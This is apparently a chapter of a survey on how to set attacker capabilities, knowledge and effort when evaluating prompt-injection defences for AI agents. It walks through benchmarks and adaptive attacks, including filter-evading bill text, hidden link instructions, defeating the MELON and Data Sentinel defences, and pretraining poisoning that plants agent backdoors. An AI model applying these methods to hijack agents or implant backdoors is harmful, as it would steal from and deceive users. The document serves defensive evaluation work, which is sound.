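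The share of tool output that the attacker controls also varies between settings. In the Slack setting, where the attacker places text in web pages, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the rate is this high because the attacker controls much of what the tools return.

*AgentDojo* calls a static set of attacks unsatisfactory because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular one. The benchmark is designed so that other researchers can replace the attack, and it includes a score that counts a case as a success if any of several attack texts works. Even so, according to *AutoDojo*, researchers usually evaluate defences against the fixed strings that come with benchmarks like AgentDojo.

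### AutoDojo: an attacker who sees only successes

The attacker in *AutoDojo* can change the injected text but must leave the rest of the document alone, because heavier changes might arouse suspicion. They don't know what the user will ask, so a single text has to work for any request that leads the agent to the document. The score of a text x is

$$S_C(x)=\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf{1}[\,g\text{ is performed in case }c\mid x\,]$$

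Here C is the set of test cases whose user requests lead the agent to read the same document, and g is the attacker's goal. If ten requests lead to the document and the agent carries out the goal in three of them, the score is 3. The argument for this feedback is that a thief who diverts payments can count the payments that arrive but not the agents that ignored the injected text.

The search starts by scoring existing attacks, including AgentDojo's standard text. The software then gives a frontier model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests) the five best texts so far and their scores. The model generates possible reasons why some worked and others failed, a guess at which family of defence might be active, and one new text. The software tries the new text on the defended agent and adds the score to the list. After six rounds, it returns the best of the new texts. The attacker may use a frontier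 model because anyone can rent one.

In one example, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the defence was PIGuard, a filter used here to remove sentences resembling injected instructions. The filter deleted most of the standard attack and left nothing for the agent to act on. The revised attack included a verification fee of 0.01 and a notice that the payment account had changed, as a real bill might. None of its sentences read as an order. The filter passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

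Six tries is a small number, but each one takes several runs of the agent. If ten requests lead the agent to the document, testing six texts on all ten takes 60 runs, and scoring the starting texts takes more. An attacker who posts on a busy website might get the text read that many times without effort, but a stranger who bills one company would have to send dozens of bills, and any of them could alert the accountant.

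### WASP: the powers of an ordinary site user

In WASP, the attacker can open an issue on GitLab, write a post on Reddit, or comment on either site. They cannot change the page layout, create pop-ups, or edit other people's comments. Evtimov and colleagues argue that earlier tests often gave the attacker too much power, such as control of a whole page, which only the owner of a trusted site has.

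The 21 attacker goals are concrete security violations that an agent can carry out on the copied sites, such as making the attacker an owner of the user's project or changing the email address of the user's account. Each goal is combined with two user tasks and two styles of injection, which gives 84 cases. One style puts the instructions in plain text, and the other hides them after a "#" in a link's address, where the web server ignores them but the agent can still see them after following the link.

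In WASP, the attacker can write only in certain places but knows what the user has asked the agent to do. In the main tests, the attacker names the user's task in the injected text and claims that the malicious step is necessary for it. Someone commenting on a forum would rarely know what another person has asked an agent to do there, so Evtimov and colleagues also tried a text that refers only to "your task", on two agents whose system prompts warned them about injections. With this text, the share of cases in which the agent was diverted from the user's task fell from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o.

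WASP measures both whether an attack diverts the agent and whether the agent completes the attacker's goal. A language model judges diversion from the agent's reasoning and actions, while a fixed check of the website's final state determines whether the goal was achieved. OpenAI's o1 was diverted in 85.7% of cases but completed the attacker's goal in only 16.7%. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence", and this protection does not last as agents improve. In later tests by Liao and colleagues, where the agent had to find its own way to the injected text, attacks succeeded 83% of the time against Claude 4.5 Opus and 50% of the time against Claude 4.6 Opus, which has stronger defences.

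### Reasons of principle and reasons of convenience

Some limits on an attacker come from the deployment, and others exist only because of how the test was built. An evaluator can tell them apart by asking whether a limit would remain if they had unlimited money and a perfect copy of the real product. WASP's ban on pop-ups would remain, because ordinary GitLab users cannot create them. RedTeamCUA's rule that the attacker cannot change the user's request would also remain. AutoDojo's limit of six rounds would not, since a real attacker could keep going.

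Choices made for convenience can help the attacker. GPT-4o often failed to reach the page with the injection, so Liao and colleagues couldn't observe how it would respond to the text in those runs. They added a setting in which a script takes the agent straight to that page. This is a sensible way to study resistance, but it guarantees that the agent reaches the injection. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know the user's request, but to test high-risk conditions they study cases in which the request happens to match the injected text.

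They also insert text by editing the website's database, which makes the attack easy to repeat. This gives the attacker no extra power if the site's own form would accept the same text unchanged. Testers who use this method should check that the form would do so, because real forms may shorten text or alter its special characters.

Other such choices weaken the attacker. Two of the defences in *AutoDojo* rely on a second language model. To save money, the search ran against versions of these defences that used a cheaper model, while the final scores come from versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who practised on the GPT-4o versions might do better.

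*AutoDojo* also omits AgentDojo's office setting, where long documents overwhelmed the agents. In 52.9% of cases there, the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which would have given the search little useful feedback. That is a good reason for the omission, but anyone deploying an office assistant should know about it.

*AutoDojo* also requires the search to return a new text, even if an existing attack scored higher, so that the experiment measures what revision adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best. Because of this rule, the reported rate is sometimes lower than that of the standard attack.

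The b3 benchmark mixes both kinds of reason. Bazinska and colleagues argue that a single call to a model contains everything the model's answer depends on, so models can be compared call by call without building whole agents around them. For example, a test might give a coding assistant a poisoned file of project rules and check whether the assistant adds a malicious package. This argument is a reason of principle when choosing a model, but a poor reason when judging whether an agent is safe, because the software around the model might block the harmful action.

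They use a fixed set of attacks because they know of no openly available method for generating strong attacks automatically, and hiring people to attack every new model is too slow. So they built a game around ten scenarios, each with three levels of defence, and collected 194,331 different attacks from its players. They based the benchmark on these attacks and used it to test 34 models. The attacks suit the scenarios, but nobody revises them for new models.

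Designers also reuse choices from earlier work. *AutoDojo* explains its attacker's knowledge and feedback in detail but keeps AgentDojo's settings and attacker goals unchanged. WASP's two websites come from VisualWebArena, a set of test sites for measuring how well agents browse. Liao and colleagues use the operating system Ubuntu because earlier research did, and open their injections with the "important message" wording used in AgentDojo. Evtimov and colleagues argue at length for limiting what the attacker can write to, but give little argument for assuming that the attacker knows the user's goal.

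Attacker capabilities taken from a benchmark may still fit, but the evaluator has to check them against their own system. AutoDojo's feedback suits the bill-paying agent well, because the stranger sees only whether money arrives. However, AutoDojo also requires the attacker to leave the rest of the document alone, which doesn't fit because the stranger writes the whole bill. WASP's limits would be too strict for the same reason. ASB's attacker can write in the system prompt, so they would be an insider.

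### Why the rates cannot share one ranking

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran GPT-4o on both AgentDojo and ASB. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 57.69% on AgentDojo and 68.75% on ASB. ASB forces the attacker's tool into the set of tools that the agent can use, so its higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that its attack is stronger. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped forcing the tool in, the success rate on ASB fell from 70% to 9.25%. Most of the successes therefore depended on the tool already being installed, which a real attacker would have to achieve first.

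The two benchmarks also count attack success differently. AgentDojo mainly checks what changed in the simulated world, while ASB counts any call to the attacker's tool, even if the tool does something harmless. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence in which a second model removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. It reduced the attack success rate to 0% on AgentDojo but only to 16.33% on ASB, and they attribute the remaining successes to calls that looked harmless.

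In another respect, ASB's attacker is oddly weak, because its malicious tools have names such as "DNSPoisoning", which a real attacker would be unlikely to choose. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, replaced these with neutral names such as "DNSConfiguration" without changing the goal or the scoring. The success rate rose by 11.67 percentage points on GPT-5-mini and by 13.21 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

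Alarming words may be only part of the explanation. On MCPTox, a benchmark whose attacker hides instructions in tool descriptions, Karamchandani and colleagues found that an alarming name lowered GPT-5-mini's rate by 11.00 points, but a harmless name of the same length and form lowered it by 8.54. On AgentDojo, where the attacker misuses the agent's ordinary tools, giving one of the tools an alarming name changed GPT-4o-mini's rate by only half a point. The effect of a name therefore depends on how the attack works.

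In the second case, two benchmarks, WASP and RedTeamCUA, place almost the same limits on where the attacker can write. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 3.6% of the time in WASP and 42.9% of the time in RedTeamCUA. In WASP, the agent had to log in and find its way around the site, and the attacker's goals were on that site. The RedTeamCUA figure comes from the setting in which a script takes the agent to the injection, and the attacker's goals concern files and programs on the user's computer. The agents' software and the wording of the attacks also differed.

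These two rates don't show how much each difference contributed. By WASP's other measure, the attack diverted the same agent in 53.6% of cases, which suggests that resistance to the injected text explains only part of the gap. A buyer who saw only the 3.6% rate might conclude that Claude 3.7 Sonnet resists injections well, when it had mostly failed to finish what the attacker asked.

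## Choosing between a realistic and a worst-case attacker

WASP withholds some powers from the attacker because ordinary users of a website don't have them. *Bounded Agents* instead assumes that the attacker already controls the model. This disagreement is older than AI agents. Some researchers want evaluators to grant only what real attackers can do and would bother to do, while others want them to grant the most an attacker could have, so that the result also covers attackers not yet seen.

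### The case for realism

By 2018, researchers had proposed dozens of ways to protect image classifiers from small malicious changes to a picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that well over fifty papers assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, but found no convincing example.

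Many of these papers described a hypothetical attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this attacker could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Similarly, people who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers tolerate obvious changes.

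In both cases the realistic attacker has more freedom than the attacker in the papers. Gilmer and colleagues tested the effect of this freedom on a defence built to withstand small changes to every pixel, the best then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. When they changed the background as much as they liked but left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. They also drew a randomly placed line across the image. This attack needed no access to the model's weights, and it took a median of six tries to make the classifier err.

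Preparing for the wrong attacker also has a cost, since many of the defences made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagreed with the others. He thought that work on small changes could still be useful as basic research, and that the choice of a model should depend on how often an attacker is present. Suppose an undefended model has error rate $c_0$ on ordinary inputs and $a_0$ on attacked ones, a defended model has $c_1$ and $a_1$, and a share p of inputs comes from attackers. If all errors are equally costly, the defended model is better when

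$$p > \frac{c_1-c_0}{(c_1-c_0)+(a_0-a_1)}$$

One defence in the paper reduced errors only if more than 7.1% of inputs were attacks. A company that expects attacks on 0.1% of inputs would make fewer errors without that defence.

Apruzzese and colleagues stated the realist position in the title of a 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". This collaboration between industry and academia could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) counted over 7,700 publications from a decade of research on adversarial examples in image classification, all citing one early paper. They knew of no documented case in which a criminal had used gradient-based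 examples to cause harm in a live system. People who try to fool cameras usually do something simple, such as wearing a mask.

The lack of known cases of real attackers using gradients is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker without gradients can still search for an attack that works. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever works best and repeats. A gradient-based attack follows nearly the same strategy, but calculates which changes to make instead of guessing. An evaluator who withholds gradients to keep the attacker realistic should therefore still let them revise their attack.

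### What outsiders can reach in practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) compares the assumptions of attack research with the access that companies actually give. Between April and July 2023, 271 people working with AI in industry answered an anonymous 43-question survey, and 201 of those people finished it. Grosse and colleagues recruited the unpaid participants through social media, online communities and personal contacts.

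| Ability | Common assumption in research | Practitioners' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alter training data | 10–30% of the data, in 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers | Under 10.7% took that share of their data from public sources; 30.3% took none |
| Query the model | 100 to 1,000 queries, in 8 of 11 papers on black-box attacks that fool a model | 4.8% set a limit in that range; 36.5% allowed no queries and 15.6% any number |
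| Submit inputs and see the weights | Both, in white-box research | 4.1% gave outsiders both |

The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, was to let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes too capable an attacker, although each of the six kinds of attack they examined was possible against some respondents' systems.

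The row on queries makes the research look less realistic than it is. An attack that needs a few hundred queries also works where the company allows any number, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100. The survey is also limited because its respondents were mostly in Europe and North America and could report only the routes they knew about. Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products like ChatGPT. Someone testing an agent that reads strangers' email can therefore learn little from the exact percentages, but can ask the same questions about their own system.

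For agents, the complaint is about how much of the environment the attacker is allowed to change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, object to earlier work that let the attacker change anything the agent might read. They accept that this assumption helps to validate defences, but argue that it overstates what attackers can do and so gives a poor estimate of real performance. They limit their own attacker to places an outsider could realistically write to. That attacker is still skilled, and one of their tests used an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning.

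Evaluators can more easily defend realistic limits on an attacker's access than on the attacker's skill. They can check access by inspecting the system, for example to see whether strangers can write to the supplier list, but they can't check how clever or patient the next attacker will be.

### The case for the worst case

A defence may stay in use for years after someone estimates what attackers can do, and attackers improve in the meantime. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven of nine recently published defences, argues that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Even Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who want more realistic tests, expected automation to reduce the expertise that attackers need. Attackers' access can also change. A company may limit outsiders to 50 queries today and remove the limit next month. Grosse and colleagues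 warn against security assessments that rely on such settings.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) gives two reasons why white-box testing became the most common choice in robustness research. Full access allows the strongest attacks, which give the most accurate measure of a defence. White-box testing also follows Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

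They also give the worst case a mathematical form:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\in C(x)} d\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big), \qquad \underline{\delta}(x)\le\delta^*(x)\le\overline{\delta}(x)$$

Here f is the model, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use in place of x, and d measures how far the output moves. The worst case, δ*, is usually too hard to compute, but researchers can bound it from both sides. The distance that any permitted attack moves the output is a lower bound. A proof that no permitted input can move the output further than some amount gives an upper bound.

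The upper bound covers attackers nobody foresaw, because it makes no assumption about how they choose their input. Ordinary software can provide a similar guarantee. If the payment tool in the bill-paying example refuses any account that isn't on the supplier list, no wording of a bill can send money elsewhere, however capable the attacker is.

However, a worst-case test covers only the attacker abilities that its designers thought to include, so its guarantee doesn't extend beyond C(x). A thief who gets their own account onto the supplier list is outside C(x), just as a new background was outside the limits of the digit classifier's defence.

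Most tests of language models also report only the best attack the testers found, which doesn't set an upper bound on how well an attack could do. Schwinn and colleagues noted in early 2025 that automated attacks on these models did worse than attacks written by hand. Giving testers the weights does not ensure that they find the worst input. And if Herley is right that experience rarely gives a reason to remove a feared ability from the list of attacker capabilities, an evaluator who grants every ability will keep guarding against attacks that may never come.

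### Data poisoning: an assumption that changed

In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in a model's training data to change what the model learns. The usual aim is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Language models learn from huge collections of public web pages, so an outsider can attempt such an attack by publishing text.

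Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data, for example 0.1%. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so the same percentage means more documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). At that length, 0.1% of the training data is about 7,000 documents for their smallest model and 155,000 for their largest. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be the hardest to poison.

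Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in total.

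The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, about 600 times less than the 0.1% that earlier work had assumed.

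Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. When Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, they fine-tuned a finished model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

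The study leaves open whether a few hundred documents could do serious damage, because gibberish is a simple behaviour and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Souly and colleagues also did not go on to train their pretrained models as assistants, and they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic adds that the main difficulty for attackers was getting their text into the training data at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

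Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard it is to get text in through comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments instead of posting them. Of 181,857 pages from a large public web crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 0.13% for a page picked at random:

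$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013$$

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. That may be optimistic, because their comments averaged under 40 words, much shorter than the documents on which the figure of 250 is based. Having a model rewrite the training text, as some developers now do, also removed gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Poisoning through advertisements did not work, because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

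Researchers had already planted harmful backdoors in agents by tampering with their fine-tuning or stored memory, which outsiders usually can't reach. Until late 2026, it was not known whether poisoning the pretraining text alone could do the same. In August, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautioned that the 250-document result did not show that an attacker could make a frontier model steal data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) then poisoned only the first stage of training, used clean data for the rest, and built agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. They gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if the agent did this at least once.

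When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data and used an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of requests for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. With a rare string planted in the agent's input as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% for the largest model. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it succeeded on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. They did not test the file path with so few documents, so it is unclear how many the higher success rates require.

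Other results from 2026 suggest that no single number will fit every poisoning attack. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on people's preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning but barely affected the one Hu and colleagues planted earlier. The percentage of poisoned data may still be the right unit if the attacker only wants to make a model worse in general, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that this damage grows roughly as a power of that percentage.

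Before October 2025, an evaluator could reasonably have argued that outsiders could not poison a large model. That argument no longer works for simple backdoors and is in doubt for harmful actions. The change came from research rather than an incident. Researchers measured what the attack needs and found that it depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Earlier arguments had relied on percentages, including those from evaluators who favored a realistic attacker and objected that the assumed percentages were too high.

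### A rule for granting a capability

Neither side's approach works alone. An evaluator who waits for incidents would have missed the poisoning result, and one who grants everything ends up with a test that every system fails. A workable compromise is to grant the attacker an ability if at least one of these conditions holds:

- attackers have used it in real incidents
- it is cheap for the attacker
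- wrongly leaving it out could lead to harm that is both severe and hard to reverse.

Evaluators should test any other attacker ability as a separate tier by repeating the test with that ability added. They should report the result next to the main one, without averaging the two.

Incidents should involve a similar target and a similar gain for the attacker. Otherwise nearly any capability meets the condition, because some intelligence agency has probably used it against someone. Catalogues of observed attacks, such as MITRE's ATT&CK, are a good place to look for incidents. Finding none is only weak evidence that an attack is unrealistic when the kind of system is only a year or two old.

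Cost should include every step of the attack, because the hardest step determines whether anyone attempts it. Language models made phishing emails cheaper to write, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no clear jump in reported phishing after ChatGPT's release. One industry group saw phishing drop sharply in 2023 when a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that writing the emails had not been the main obstacle. Similarly, in the poisoning case, an attacker can easily write 250 documents but would have difficulty getting them into the training data.

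The condition about harm requires harm that is both severe and permanent, since many severe failures are quickly repaired and many permanent ones are trivial. The evaluator must also be able to describe how an attacker would get the ability, even at great expense. Otherwise, the size of the imagined harm is no reason to grant the attacker that ability. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) similarly counts a failure as a successful attack only if a feasible path leads to it under a stated threat model.

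### Applying the rule to the bill-paying agent

For this example, "cheap" means at most 9 points on the Common Criteria scale, the top of its lowest band. Suppose also that the payment tool caps payouts at $5,000 a day and that an accountant compares the action log with the bank statement every Friday. A thief who hides payments from the log can then steal at most $25,000 in a working week before the accountant notices, which would hurt this company but not ruin it.

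| Capability | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send a bill as a stranger | Grant | 0 points, and false bills are an old fraud |
| Place chosen text in the log through a bill | Grant | 7 points |
| Rehearse on a copy of the agent | Grant | 8 points |
| Send a bill from a real supplier's mailbox | Grant | 9 points, and thieves already do this |
| Change an account number on the supplier list | Grant | 11 points, but a familiar fraud |
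| Alter or delete log entries, as an administrator | Grant if the security claim covers staff | 10 points, but insiders have covered their tracks this way |
| Rewrite the payment tool's description | Separate tier | 20 points, and the daily limit caps the loss |
| Alter or delete log entries, as an outsider | Separate tier | 21 points, and the Friday check limits the loss |
| Poison the model's training data | Separate tier | Expensive and uncertain, with a small prize |

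Criminals often get a supplier's account number changed by writing to a clerk and pretending to be that supplier, so the company should expect it. Judging by cost alone would have left out the supplier list.

An outsider who alters the log is the hardest case to classify. Intruders do clear logs after ordinary break-ins, and a stricter evaluator might count those as incidents. The argument for a separate tier is that few people would do two months of expert work to hide a theft of at most $25,000. Without the daily limit, the thief could empty the company's account in an afternoon and withdraw the money before Friday. The harm would then be severe and hard to reverse, so the ability would belong in the main test.

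Evaluators still have to test a separate tier. Sakib and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash is far more vulnerable to malicious text in a tool's description than in its output. If the bill-paying agent uses that model, it could do well on the main test but show a serious weakness in the tier for the tool's description.

The company can't train a poisoned model to test the last row, but it can use the method from *Bounded Agents* and insert a malicious payment call itself. This tests whether the payment tool and the detector would stop such a call, whatever caused the model to make it. The model's developer, by contrast, should assume in its main test that the attacker can poison the model if that model runs commands on millions of computers. A backdoor could harm all of them at once, and removing it might mean training the model again from scratch.

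The company also has to apply the rule again whenever the system changes. For instance, adding a file tool that can edit the log could reduce the effort an outsider needs to tamper with it to 5 points. That would be low enough to move the ability into the main test, even with the daily limit and the Friday check still in place.

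## Setting the attacker's knowledge and effort

After choosing what the attacker can do, the evaluator still has to decide what the attacker knows and how hard they try. In the main test of the bill-paying agent, a stranger can send bills and rehearse on a copy of the agent. The evaluator chooses whether the stranger knows which filter the company uses and whether they rehearse six times or twenty thousand times. Either choice can greatly change the measured success rate, even though the stranger's abilities stay the same.

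### Secrets a defender may keep

Kerckhoffs's principle goes back to an 1883 work on military ciphers, in which Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that only the key should need to be secret. Many people have to know a cipher's design, so it tends to leak, and replacing it can take years, while the owner of a key can change it the same day.

To apply Kerckhoffs's principle to an AI system, an evaluator can ask whether the defender could quickly replace a secret after a leak, and whether an attacker could work it out by using the system. It is fair to withhold a secret from the simulated attacker if the defender can replace it and the attacker can't extract it. The attacker should get all other information about the defence. For the bill-paying company, this might give:

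| Secret | Quick to replace? | Can an outsider extract it? | Withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator's password | Yes | No, if it is long and random | Yes |
| A random code that the payment tool requires and the model never sees | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent's prompt | Yes | Often, by getting the agent to repeat it | No |
| The amount above which an accountant reviews a payment | Yes | Yes, by sending bills of different sizes | No |
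| Which filter the company bought | No | Often, by seeing which texts it blocks | No |

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much a defence called MELON benefited from a secret it shouldn't rely on. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. Summarising gives the agent no reason to take an action such as making a payment, so if the second run makes a tool call that also appeared in the first, MELON concludes that the tools' output contained an injection. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run.

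An automated attack given no information about the defence MELON succeeded in 76% of cases on the model Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find texts that triggered the malicious call only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attack full details of MELON's design, it soon found a better method, telling the agent to ignore the injected instructions if it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

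Changing the substitute request regularly might not help much. One text that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro told the agent to make the malicious call only if it was doing the user's actual task, so the attack would work whatever substitute request the second run used. The attacker would have to know the user's task, but that is easy to guess for an agent that only pays bills.

Even a secret that is replaceable and hard to extract may not protect the system. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The defender can change the key at any time. Nasr and colleagues defeated this defence in every case they tried by finding texts that let the detector repeat the key but still switched the main model to the attacker's task.

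Real attackers often don't know which defence they face, so an evaluator estimating this year's losses could reasonably test both with attackers who know and with attackers who don't. An evaluator who wants to claim that the defence holds needs to test it against attackers who know. Giving an automated attacker more information doesn't always raise its measured success, because it may use the information badly.

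### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr and colleagues describe many successful attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores each by trying it on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates its method of proposing new ones. It repeats this until a text works or the budget runs out. They used four families of attack that follow this pattern:

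- Gradient methods need the model's weights. Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model to write better texts. For each case it had 32 sessions of five tries, and the training favoured whatever scored well.
- Search keeps a pool of texts and has a language model write variations on them. A second model rates each result from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per case.
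- Human attackers entered a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know that it might have a defence.

The score in this loop matters because it shows the attacker which failed text came closest to working. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gave 0.4 points if the agent called the right tool and up to 0.6 more for the right details, and counted only a near-perfect score as a success. If a text gets the agent to call the payment tool with the wrong account number, the attacker knows to keep that text and work on the number. The count of successes in *AutoDojo* serves the same purpose.

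An automated attacker can also exploit a badly designed score. In tests of the defence StruQ, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, which raised its score without revealing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### What adaptive attacks have found

In an early demonstration, CAISI tested the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases in AgentDojo's office setting. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the user tasks. The best one succeeded in 81% of cases on the remaining tasks, which the testers had not used when writing it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about a particular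 deployment.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table shows the results of the automated search against seven of these defences, on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The "fixed" attack is AgentDojo's standard text.

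| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
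| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Second run with a different request | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The other five defenses did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 96% of the time, up from 5% with the fixed attack. Against RPO, which adds protective wording to the prompt, reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time and gradient attacks 96%. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, a training method against harmful requests, succeeded 100% of the time, and StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case tested.

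The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so only the adaptive attack shows any effect of the defences on that model. Spotlighting, for example, reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. None of the defences on GPT-5 Mini failed more than 90% of the time, so the "above 90%" figure depends partly on the model. The contrast with the original papers also slightly overstates the effect of adaptation, because the fixed attack already succeeded 15–28% of the time against five of the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only 39% of ordinary user tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

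Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But up to 500 people attacked each scenario, and the search ran only once on each. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The people's combined success rate of 100% is a good guide for an agent that reads a popular website, where many people may try to attack it, but it overstates what a single attacker could do.

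Nasr and colleagues' 12 defences did not include any that commit the agent to a plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would almost always fail against those in the chosen scenarios. Some evidence also suggests that defences outside the model resist attacks better. One such defence, Progent, checks each tool call against a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* found that Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% on a small model, and that a handmade adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. That test used a single attack template, so it's weak evidence that a stronger attacker would also fail.

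The attacker in *AutoDojo*, who sees only successes and gets six rounds, has much less to work with, but still did considerably better than the fixed attack on agents using GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions, and DRIFT checks the agent's actions against a plan. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack succeeded only 4.6% of the time against PIGuard, so the size of the increase again depends on the model.

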